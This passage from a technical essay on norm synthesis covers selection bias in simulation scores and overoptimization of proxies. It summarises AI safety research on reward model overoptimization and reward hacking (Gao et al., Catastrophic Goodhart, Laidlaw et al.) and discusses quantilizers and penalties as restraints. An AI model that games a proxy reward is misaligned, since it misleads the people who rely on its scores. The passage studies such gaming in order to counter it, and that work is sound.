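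*SAGE* (2026) applies the formula to a search for better language-model prompts. The winning prompts' gains added up to 29.4%, a total the paper describes as optimistically biased. Measurement noise was larger than the real variation between prompts, so the correction removed more than half of each winner's lead over the average.

### Search settings that preserve or remove luck

Montes and Sierra write that carrying the five best candidates over to the next generation guarantees that the best score will never fall. That depends on whether the program scores the five again, which they do not specify.

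If the program keeps the old scores, the best recorded score never falls, but a lucky score also remains for the rest of the search. The program keeps selecting the norms with that score for breeding, and better norms with ordinary luck may fail to replace them. The search also stops after 50 rounds without a new best score, so one very lucky score could end it early.

If the program scores the five candidates again on new runs, luck affects their scores less, but the best score can then fall from one generation to the next. A good compromise is to keep adding each candidate's new runs to its existing average. At 500 runs per round, a candidate that survives 20 rounds has a score based on 10,000 runs, and its first, lucky 500 make up only a twentieth of the total.

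Stopping at a threshold causes a related bias. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that results from accepting any uncertain option because its estimate passes a threshold, even without comparing it to other options. With ten runs each, a candidate whose expected fairness score is 0.80 would pass the tax model's threshold of 0.9 about one time in 42, so a generation of 100 such candidates would probably contain two or three that passed. With 500 runs, such a candidate would have to score nearly 12 standard errors above its expected value to pass, which practically never happens.

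The published scores of 0.93 and 0.95 are well above the 0.9 threshold, so they almost certainly didn't pass it by luck. The two searches that combined equality and fairness ended at 0.66 and 0.74. Since they never reached 0.9, they must have continued until they stopped improving or ran out of rounds, which gave them more chances to produce a high score by luck.

The third setting concerns random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers. Scoring every candidate on the same 500 seeds makes comparisons fairer, because all candidates face the same starting wealth and much the same luck in catching evaders. If the runs are independent and two scores each have a standard error of 0.005, their difference has a standard error of 0.007. If shared seeds give the scores a correlation of 0.9, that standard error falls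 to about 0.002.

However, the search can then tailor the norms to those 500 histories. Scoring the winner again on the same seeds gives false reassurance, because it will return exactly the same number whether or not the norms work in other histories.

Using more seeds reduces this tailoring. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) prove a version of this in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* for robots trained on a sample of slightly different simulators, and their argument also works for a sample of runs. A norm system's average score over 501 histories equals the average of its scores on the 501 subsets that each leave out one history. Choosing one system for all 501 histories means using it on every subset, while choosing separately for each subset allows a different winner each time. The best score on 501 histories therefore can't exceed the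 average of the best scores on the subsets of 500, so the bias shrinks, on average, as the number of histories grows.

### Re-scoring the finalists on fresh seeds

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to score the winning norm again on runs that played no part in choosing it. The designer should set aside a block of seeds before the search and keep them out of it. Since the new runs are independent of the old ones, the winner's earlier luck doesn't affect them, and the new score is right on average.

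This guarantee is easy to lose. If the designer re-scores twenty finalists and reports the highest of the new scores, that score is a maximum too. With twenty equally good finalists, it would be about 1.9 standard errors too high. A safer plan uses separate seeds for each of three jobs:

- The search proposes norms and produces a shortlist of, say, twenty.
- A new batch of 2,000 runs for each finalist decides which one wins.
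- A final batch of 10,000 runs for the winner alone gives the score to report.

The last two jobs take 50,000 runs in total, as many as a single generation of the published search. Every job should use the same scoring function, because otherwise a drop in the score might come from a change in the function.

The report should give the fresh score with its confidence interval. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. For example, a fairness score of 0.926 from 10,000 fresh runs would have an interval from 0.924 to 0.928. Publishing the search score too lets readers see from the difference how much luck inflated it. A designer who dislikes the final score and switches to the runner-up has made another selection, and needs to score the runner-up on new seeds.

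When norms are chosen on one half of the data and scored on the other, the fresh score is an unbiased estimate for the norms that won. Some researchers describe this method as biased downward because they compare that score with the best candidate's. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains that the method tends to underestimate the true maximum. The winning norms may not be the best on the list, so on average their score is at or below that of the best candidate. This underestimate does no harm to an authority that is about to introduce the winner, because it needs the winner's own score.

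Splitting the runs leaves fewer for choosing the winner, because some must be held back for the final score. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, found that the best way to split a fixed set of data depends heavily on the problem and that a poor choice can give very inaccurate estimates. Norm designers are less constrained, since they can usually run more simulations.

### Deciding which finalists get more runs

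Choosing the best norms and estimating their value are different tasks, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on which task the decision-maker cares about. To estimate the value of the chosen norms, researchers can rerun the simulation with fresh random seeds. To choose the norms, they can use ranking-and-selection methods, which statisticians developed for deciding how many runs to give each candidate.

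In one group of methods, the designer first chooses the smallest difference in score that matters. The method then makes enough runs to find the best candidate with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whenever its lead is at least that large. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 per run, telling two candidates apart takes about 780 runs each when they differ by 0.01. It takes about 78,000 runs each when they differ by 0.001, although people in the society probably wouldn't notice a difference that small.

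Another group divides a fixed number of runs so as to make a wrong choice as unlikely as possible. The candidates that need the most runs are those with noisy scores and those close to the leader. Among the candidates behind the leader, a common rule makes the number of runs proportional to

(standard deviation of one run / distance behind the leader)²

Suppose that after a first round finalist A scores 0.930, B scores 0.925 and C scores 0.900, all with a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs. C is six times as far behind A as B is, so the rule gives B 36 times as many runs as C, and gives A about as many as B. Out of 14,600 runs, A and B get 7,200 each and C gets 200. If the first-round scores are accurate, the chance of B coming out ahead of A is then about 0.6%, compared with 2% if the designer had divided the runs equally. C needs only 200 runs because it trails A by 0.030, which is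 large enough to detect with that many.

The first-round scores are noisy, so good implementations allocate runs in small batches and recalculate after each batch. They should also give every finalist a reasonable minimum number of runs at the start. Otherwise the best candidate might score badly in its first few runs by chance and never receive enough further runs to correct its score.

### Errors that more runs leave in place

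Running more simulations does not change simulator error or proxy error. In the first section's small-town example, even an unlimited number of runs would have removed only 0.02 of the 0.55 gap.

Fresh seeds have the same limitation, since they start new histories of the same society. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of this problem. A model predicts an outcome from the level of a treatment, using data in which treatments were assigned at random. The model is accurate on those data, and the researcher checks the chosen treatment on a separate sample. But the model has the wrong form, and the optimizer picks a treatment in a region with few data, where the model predicts a large benefit and the actual benefit is zero. The paper calls the example stylized but argues that ordinary methods such as linear regression behave similarly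 when there are many variables.

If a simulator is based on tax rates between 20% and 30%, a million runs at 79% would give a very narrow confidence interval for the score but wouldn't show whether real people would pay. Once the interval is narrower than any difference the designer cares about, the remaining computing time is better spent on changing the simulator's assumptions than on more runs with the same ones.

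## Deciding how hard to search

Testing more candidate norms can make the selected norms worse through overoptimization, while extra simulation runs at worst waste computing time. AI safety researchers have measured this effect in reward models, which predict human judgments.

### The gold reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measures how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in their place. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs written by a language model. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.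 Because the gold model could grade any answer cheaply, they could track its score, which was the real target, while they optimized against a proxy.

They optimized the proxy reward in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

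To compare amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the answers given now, of

log( probability of the answer now / its probability under the original model )

where log is the natural logarithm. If a system always gives an answer that the original gave one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, and these curves fitted the gold reward:

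- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The starting point counts as zero reward. The number a measures the early benefit of optimizing, and b measures how quickly that benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. They doubt that the other formula works very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

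Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In a comparison of only two language model sizes, the larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's.

If the proxy's errors and the gold reward were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, just more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

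### What later work confirmed and limited

The pattern has held up, though it isn't universal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a finding that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods, such as best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges, some of which reason before giving a verdict. It finds early gains and late reversals, but reporting only the best version from each training run hides the reversals. Each curve comes from a single run, so luck may explain part of any one reversal.

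In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one, and collected 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they built the proxies, but it shows that optimizing an imperfect measure often doesn't cause this drop.

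In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that staying close to the original model may not be enough protection when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose a system behaves as before except that, one time in 1,000, it produces something the original would produce one time in a billion. This adds at most 0.02 to the KL divergence. If the proxy gives that outcome a reward of a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000, but the system is hardly more useful. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, for which a KL penalty can work well, but they warn that future rewards may differ.

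Because alignment scores are bounded, behaving differently in one run out of 1,000 can raise their average by at most 0.002. The same trick could have a larger effect on a score with no upper limit, such as total wealth.

### The same calculation for norms

A designer who draws n norm systems at random and keeps the best is doing best-of-n sampling, with norm systems in place of answers. The divergence from a single random draw then depends only on n. Rank all possible norm systems by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n lands at rank u with density n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

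KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 100 draws this is 3.6, so d is 1.9. For 50,000 draws, the most evaluations that Montes and Sierra's search could make, it is 9.8, and d is 3.1. The largest best-of-n test by Gao and colleagues reached about 10, so a random search with 50,000 draws would fall within the range they studied.

Suppose, for illustration, that norms followed the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25. The best of 100 draws would gain 1.00, almost exactly the curve's peak. The best of 50,000 would gain 0.68, so 500 times as much work would lose about a third of the benefit. But nobody knows a or b for norms, and there are good reasons to doubt that norms follow a curve of this shape.

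A reward model learns from examples and becomes unreliable away from them, whereas a hand-written formula can be wrong everywhere. For example, the tax model's fairness score leaves out law-abiding taxpayers under mild and harsh norms alike. A simulator fitted to data is more like a reward model, because the data support its predictions within some range. The gains from larger proxies and more data are therefore more likely to carry over to fitted simulators than to hand-written formulas.

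The search problem is also much smaller, since the tax norms have twelve parameters and language models have billions. A norm search may reach the highest score available, after which more searching changes nothing and the intended value levels off. The search still ends with bad norms if those score highest.

Genetic search also differs from random sampling because each generation starts from the previous winners. If it narrows each of eleven free parameters to a tenth of its range, and the parameters are independent, the divergence from a uniform random draw is 11 × log 10, or about 25. Random sampling would need roughly 270 billion draws to reach the same divergence, so the figure of 9.8 may badly understate how hard a genetic algorithm has searched.

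Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with their own methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same effect, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare optimizers. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. For norms, this suggests plotting the intended value against the alignment score rather than against the number of candidates.

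### Does a stronger search find different norms?

*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) compares four evolutionary algorithms on an adapted version of the tax model. Each algorithm searched for norms that serve both equality and fairness, with up to 100 candidates in each of 500 generations, and the researchers repeated every search 30 times. Each search returned a set of compromises between the two values. The researchers graded each set by its hypervolume, which is roughly the area it covers on a chart of the two scores.

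Three algorithms averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, with no statistically significant difference between them. The fourth, MOMBI2, averaged 0.03, but it was one of the two best when the search covered five values instead of two. A search with a budget of 50,000 candidates can therefore be strong or very weak, depending on the algorithm.

The norms that Riad and colleagues selected look quite different from Montes and Sierra's:

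| | Tax rates, poorest to richest segment | Chance of catching an evader | Fine rate | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra, for equality | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Montes and Sierra, for fairness | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Riad and colleagues, first solution | 78%, 52%, 61%, 56%, 63% | 92% | 48% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
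| Riad and colleagues, second solution | 2%, 16%, 36%, 26%, 36% | 99.9% | 22% | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The comparison Riad and colleagues make can't support their claim that their method achieved better results while serving two values at once. They cap the chance of catching an evader at 50%, yet both solutions go far above it. The shares of the common fund should add up to 100%, but the printed shares add up to 276% and 269%. The program may rescale these numbers before using them, though Riad and colleagues don't say so. If the cap was missing, the algorithms had an easier problem, since catching every evader makes near-perfect equality possible. The number of evaders also varied at random instead of staying at ten.

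The final choice depended on a vote as well as on the search. Simulated citizens voted on the compromises, and a citizen who cared most about the tax norm voted for the compromise with the highest rate for its own segment. This may be why the first solution taxes everyone so heavily.

The scale of the fairness scores in an earlier version of the paper by Riad and colleagues is also unreliable, because it reports scores as high as 7 from a formula that cannot exceed 1. Still, the ten best candidates for equality had equality scores within 0.007% of each other, while their fairness scores fell sharply from the first to the last. If that pattern is real, the last tiny gain in one score can make a large difference to another value.

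### An experiment that would measure the curve

Neither Montes and Sierra nor Riad and colleagues tracked an independent measure of the intended value as the search went on. Pan and colleagues came closer by comparing the true reward across networks of different sizes in their pandemic simulator. An experiment on norms could copy the gold-model design, using a richer simulator to represent society.

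The published tax model would be the proxy. In the gold simulator, agents could also work less, hide wealth and start to evade when they see others get away with it. The gold simulator's fairness formula would count what happens to law-abiding taxpayers as well as evaders. The researcher would draw 50,000 norm systems at random, score them all in the proxy, and calculate the average gold score of the system with the highest proxy score out of 10, out of 100 and so on.

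This doesn't require a new batch of draws for each n. If the candidates are sorted by proxy score, the chance that the one in position i from the bottom wins a random group of n is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(50,000, n)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Weighting the gold scores by these chances gives the average. For large n nearly all the weight falls on candidates near the top, so the expensive simulator has to score only a small part of the pool. The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches 50,000, because it then rests on very few candidates.

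The researcher should next run perhaps thirty genetic searches, save the top-scoring candidate from each generation, and plot its gold score against its proxy score. Repeating this with a proxy in which agents can evade, and then with one in which they can also work less, would show whether better simulators delay the decline in gold score. The researcher should examine each curve as well as the average, because an authority would introduce the norms found by a single search.

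A flat or rising curve would be weak evidence of safety, because the two simulators might share a fault, such as the 5% return on the common fund. That fault would then raise the gold score along with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, which leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

### Stopping early

The simplest restraint is to stop the search before the intended value falls. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop, using a geometric explanation of the fall. In their setting, every policy is a point in a region with flat walls, and each reward increases steadily in one direction. An optimizer moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a wall, then follows the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

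If the true reward increases to the north and the proxy to the northeast, walking northeast raises both. But if the walker then meets a wall that runs east-southeast, at 120 degrees clockwise from north, each metre along it in that direction raises the proxy by 0.26 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues stop optimizing once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below the sine of the largest angle that might separate the proxy and true rewards. For the walker, that sine is 0.71. Its proxy reward rises by 1 per metre before the wall and by 0.26 per metre along it, so under this rule it stops at the wall. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward.

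The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The walker knows only that the true direction lies within 45 degrees of northeast. If it had been due east, each further metre along the wall would have raised the true reward by 0.87, and the walker would have missed that gain by stopping. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may give no protection.

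Alignment scores don't change linearly with norm parameters, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to norms. But the general idea is still useful. When a search changes the norms a lot for very little extra score, further gains in score are poor evidence of further benefit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about such rules. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the true goal has no mathematical form and so nobody knows how large its extreme differences from the proxy are. They recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin. They write about general-purpose AI, but the argument applies to fairness too.

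Norm designers, however, don't have to find the point in advance. They can pause the search every twenty generations and show a panel the leading candidate's outcomes, without anyone having to live under that candidate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using an expensive source such as expert judgment to estimate how far the proxy is from the goal. If the panel's ratings fall twice in a row, the designer can go back to the candidate the panel rated highest. Selection bias will make that rating a little too high, so a new panel should rate the candidate again.

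Early stopping works only if the intended value improves before it gets worse. Some flaws do harm from the first generation, and a score threshold won't reveal them. The published fairness search could stop at a score of 0.9, but it still returned norms that impoverish people who paid their taxes.

### Choosing at random among good candidates

In 2016, Taylor proposed a different restraint, called a quantilizer. The designer chooses a base distribution, which is a way of drawing reasonable norm systems at random. The computer draws many of them, scores them, and picks one at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction q.

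Choosing from the top tenth limits the risk of hidden harm, because it makes any norm system at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one base system in 1,000 would ruin many households in a way that the score misses. The quantilizer would choose such a system at most one time in 100, even if all the ruinous systems had excellent scores. In that case, picking the single best of 50,000 draws would almost always choose a ruinous system, because the draws would include about 50 of them.

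This protection depends on how safe the base distribution is. If tax rates are drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, half of them exceed 50%, and many of the resulting systems may be terrible. Variations on rules that real towns have used would make a safer base, though they may not include a solution to a new problem. The designer must also accept whichever rule is drawn, because the limit no longer holds if they keep drawing until a favourite comes up.

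If differences in score among the top candidate laws aren't reliable, a higher score is a poor defence for choosing one over another. An authority may still find it hard to defend a law picked by lottery when another candidate scored higher.

### Penalties for leaving a baseline

The third restraint is a penalty, subtracted from the score, for moving away from a baseline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence affected the gold reward much as stopping early did, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Later work suggests that the kind of penalty makes a large difference.

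*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking against a baseline, which is a base policy such as ordinary human driving. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. A mediocre result that still beats the baseline therefore doesn't count as hacking.

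They then prove a lower limit on the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Both gains are measured from the base policy in units of its standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², takes the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its base probability, averages it over the new policy's outcomes, and subtracts 1. It penalizes outcomes that were rare under the base policy much more than KL divergence does.

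The same algebra works for a random choice among norm systems. The table shows the results for the methods above, assuming the scores in the base distribution follow a bell curve. The last column gives the correlation above which the formula guarantees an improvement over the average base system.

| Method | KL divergence | Average gain in score, in standard deviations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
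| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 2.3 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| Best of 50,000 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.9996 |

These are worst-case figures, so a search may still turn out well when the correlation is lower than required. But no survey of fairness will correlate with an alignment score at 0.9996, so the authority would have to trust the largest search without a guarantee. Going from the best of 100 to the best of 50,000 raises the score by only 1.7 standard deviations.

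Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalties on a tomato-watering grid, a language model and the three simulators that Pan and colleagues used. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
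| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The optimized policy did worse than the base policy in all five cases without a penalty, but better in all five with the best penalty. In the traffic and blood sugar cases, the penalized policy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the case closest to norm design, it achieved only 21%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

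The successful penalties compared the situations a policy led to. Penalties that compared only its actions did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the pandemic and blood sugar simulators. A slightly lower dose of insulin is a small change in action, but repeating it can push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

Norm designers can make the same mistake by measuring distance in parameters. If a small change in tax rates costs the poorest households 3% of their wealth at every step, they will have lost 26% after ten steps. A penalty on the resulting distribution of wealth would reflect this loss, but a penalty on the tax rates might be very small.

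### Does a baseline protect existing injustice?

If the baseline is the law in force, a penalty for leaving it lowers the score of every reform, including reforms that would end an injustice. Suppose a town has always exempted large landowners from its property tax. Taxing them would greatly change the distribution of wealth, so the penalty would be large, and the search would probably return a slightly adjusted exemption. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count this as a failure, because the result beats the baseline. Such caution harms the people whom the current rules already treat badly.

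A defender of the penalty can cite the Lucas critique, since simulated scores are least reliable for rules far from the present ones. That doesn't show that the present rules are acceptable, nor does it count against a reform justified without a simulation. A council can abolish the landowners' exemption because it is unfair, then search for tax rates from a baseline that no longer includes it.

Designers can also use several baselines, such as the rules of neighbouring towns, or set a minimum outcome for the worst-off group that every candidate rule must meet. These choices are political, and the people harmed by the current rules should have a say in them.

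It may also be safer to reach a distant goal in stages. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer covered the same total distance d in k equal stages and trained a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. Under their reinforcement-learning curve, the final gold reward would rise by b × d × log k. They assumed that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, and they had not tested the calculation. For norms, it suggests moving the baseline after each measured change instead of tying every later reform to the original law. But stages take time, and people go on suffering under an unjust rule while the authority collects its data. Where the injustice is plain, that delay may do more harm than an imperfect reform.

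## Choosing norms that hold up across many models

Early stopping and penalties limit how far a search can exploit a simulator's faults, but every score still comes from that one simulator. A designer can instead build several simulators that agree with the evidence and score each norm system in all of them. Norms that score well because of a fault in one simulator will often score badly in another that lacks it.

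### When different models fit the same past

Suppose a town has tried two parking fines. With a fine of 20 euros, 60% of drivers obeyed the parking rules, and with a fine of 40 euros, 65% did. At least three models of the drivers reproduce both figures exactly:

- In the straight-line model, each extra euro adds a quarter of a percentage point to compliance.
- In the fading model, each doubling of the fine adds 5 points.
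- In the backlash model, compliance rises by a quarter of a point per euro up to 40 euros, then falls at the same rate, because drivers who think a fine is unjust stop cooperating.

Modellers call it equifinality when different models fit past data equally well, so the data can't show which one to use. The choice matters here because the models recommend different norms. If the town could charge up to 160 euros, a search would select a fine of 160 euros in the straight-line or fading model, but 40 in the backlash model. More records from the years with fines of 20 and 40 euros wouldn't help, since all three models predict the same behaviour at those fines.

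In the table, each of three possible fines gets a score of 2 × compliance − 1, so 65% compliance scores 0.30. A fine's regret in a model is the best score any of the three gets in that model, minus that fine's score.

| Fine | Straight-line | Fading | Backlash | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 80 euros | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
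| 160 euros | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.37 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

A council that wants the best average score should charge 160 euros. If it wants the best worst case, it should stay at 40 euros, which scores 0.30 whichever model is right. If it wants to minimize its largest regret, it should charge 80 euros.

### What each rule demands

The average depends on how much weight each model gets, and the table weights them equally. If the council assigns a probability to the backlash model and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the 160-euro fine has the best average when that probability is below 38%, the 80-euro fine when it is between 38% and 43%, and the 40-euro fine when it is above 43%. Few councils could say whether their probability of a backlash is 35% or 45%.

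*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assign such probabilities. According to the review, the most common response is to change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. The worst-case and least-regret rules go further by selecting a policy without using probabilities.

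The worst-case rule also has a weakness, because a single model in which every fine scores badly can determine the choice. If every fine scores about −0.9 in a model of a deep recession, the choice will depend on tiny differences in that model, even if the fines differ greatly in other models. Using regret avoids this, since it compares each fine only with what was achievable in the same model.

But an option's regret depends on which other options it is compared with. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) points out that adding a third option can change which of two others the rule prefers. Suppose somebody proposes warning letters instead of fines, and the letters score 0.80 in the backlash model and −0.20 in the other two. The 80-euro fine now has a regret of 0.70 in the backlash model, while the largest regret of the 40-euro fine is still 0.60. The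 council would switch from the 80-euro fine to the 40-euro fine, even though it doesn't adopt the letters.

This causes difficulty for norm synthesis, where a genetic algorithm adds new candidates in every generation. The best score in each model also comes from a search, so it may itself be overoptimized. If the straight-line model is badly wrong about a 160-euro fine, that fine's score of 0.90 inflates the regret of every other fine. A designer can reduce this problem by calculating regret only against norms the authority would seriously consider.

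### Looking for the conditions in which a norm fails

In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed for policy analysis, the analyst simulates a proposed policy under many different assumptions and looks for conditions that the failures share. The analyst then revises the policy to cope with those conditions and tests it again. Decision makers choose a rule only after they see where each option fails.

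Suppose the council regards a parking fine as a failure if it scores below 0.20, which corresponds to compliance below 60%. The 160-euro fine fails if compliance falls by more than about 0.04 percentage points for each euro above 40. For the 80-euro fine, that limit is three times as high. The council can discuss whether drivers are likely to react that strongly without agreeing on a probability for the backlash model. It might also charge 80 euros first and raise the fine only if compliance improves. The models predict compliance of 75%, 70% and 55% at 80 euros, so the result would help to tell the models apart.

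Climate researchers have compared policies across far more models. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), they built 100 model structures from the published literature and used them to derive candidate policies. They averaged over uncertain parameters within each structure, but gave the structures no probabilities, and ranked the policies by their largest regret. The ranking favoured faster emissions cuts. The work shows that the least-regret rule is practical with 100 models, though it doesn't show that all 100 fit past data equally well.

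### Training on randomized simulators

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A policy trained in simulation can exploit errors in the simulated physics and then fail on the real machine. Domain randomization counters this by varying the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, during training. It usually maximizes the average result across these variations, so it is a version of the best-average rule.

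Muratore and colleagues added a test of whether the training has covered enough simulators:

1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets, and train a reference policy on each one, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the reference policies on the fresh simulators with the same random seeds, and record how much better the reference policies do.
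4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average gap. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again.

The gap estimates how much the candidate loses because it wasn't tailored to the new simulators. With a perfect optimizer, the estimate would be too high on average, because selection bias favours the reference policies on the simulators used to train them. That is a safe error for a stopping rule. A weak optimizer can make the estimate too low, because poor reference policies make the candidate look close to optimal.

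To get the confidence bound, the researchers resample the recorded gaps many times and average each resample. The bound is

2 × average gap − low percentile of the resampled averages

Suppose a norm designer finds an average gap of 0.03, and the fifth percentile of the resampled averages is 0.02. The bound is then 0.04, so a search with a threshold of 0.05 would stop. The designer could be about 95% confident that, averaged over simulators of this kind, no other norm system would score more than 0.04 higher.

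Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two physical machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 four-second trials with the ball, five from each of eight starting positions, and 10 eight-second trials with the pole. Policies trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained on randomized simulators succeeded in most cases.

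These results are good evidence for randomization but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt, a rival method that randomizes the simulator without that rule, also succeeded in most cases. EPOpt concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst. In simulation, it did somewhat worse under normal conditions but better in difficult ones, such as low friction, much as the worst-case rule gives up the chance of a high score.

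### A society is harder to sample than a pendulum

The guarantee holds only if the real system belongs to the family of simulators that the researchers sampled. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain of this for a real machine. Their own cart may have fallen partly outside the family, since all the policies had more trouble on the real cart than in simulation. The researchers blame effects that their simulators left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

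Still, the assumption is reasonable for a pole on a cart. Engineers know the equations of motion, can weigh the pole, and can repeat an eight-second trial as often as they like. But nobody knows the equations for a society, and randomizing a model's parameters won't correct its equations if they are wrong. In the tax model, a designer could vary the number of evaders from 5 to 50 and the return on the common fund from 0% to 10%, but all the other agents would still pay a 79% tax at every step in every simulator. The Lucas critique also applies to a society but not to a pendulum, whose friction stays the same when somebody installs a new controller.

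One response is to use real results to revise the family of models. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Muratore, Eilers and colleagues train a policy on one distribution of simulators, run it on the robot, and use the result to choose the next distribution. The simulators don't have to match the robot, as long as they produce policies that work on it. But the statistical model that chooses the distributions needs results from about 5 to 10 policies before its predictions are useful, and the experiments took 700 real trials, including trials of rival methods. A country can't try ten tax systems to calibrate a simulator, though an online marketplace could perhaps try ten fee schedules on small groups of sellers.

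### Pandemic rules under calibration errors

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, shows how norms selected in a simulator fitted to a real society perform when the fit is wrong. The simulator models the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fifty-one learning agents, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C., set how strict local restrictions are, and a federal planner sets direct payments of up to about $55 per person per day. Each agent and the planner maximizes a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output.

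The researchers fitted the model to data through November 2020 and used December to tune it. In the model, transmission in each state depended on how strict the restrictions had been 29 days earlier, and unemployment depended on past changes in the restrictions. Given the historical restrictions, the model explained 80% of the variance in unemployment and 39% of the variance in deaths relative to population in 2020. For the first four months of 2021, which the researchers did not use for fitting, it explained 54% of the variance in unemployment and 35% in deaths.

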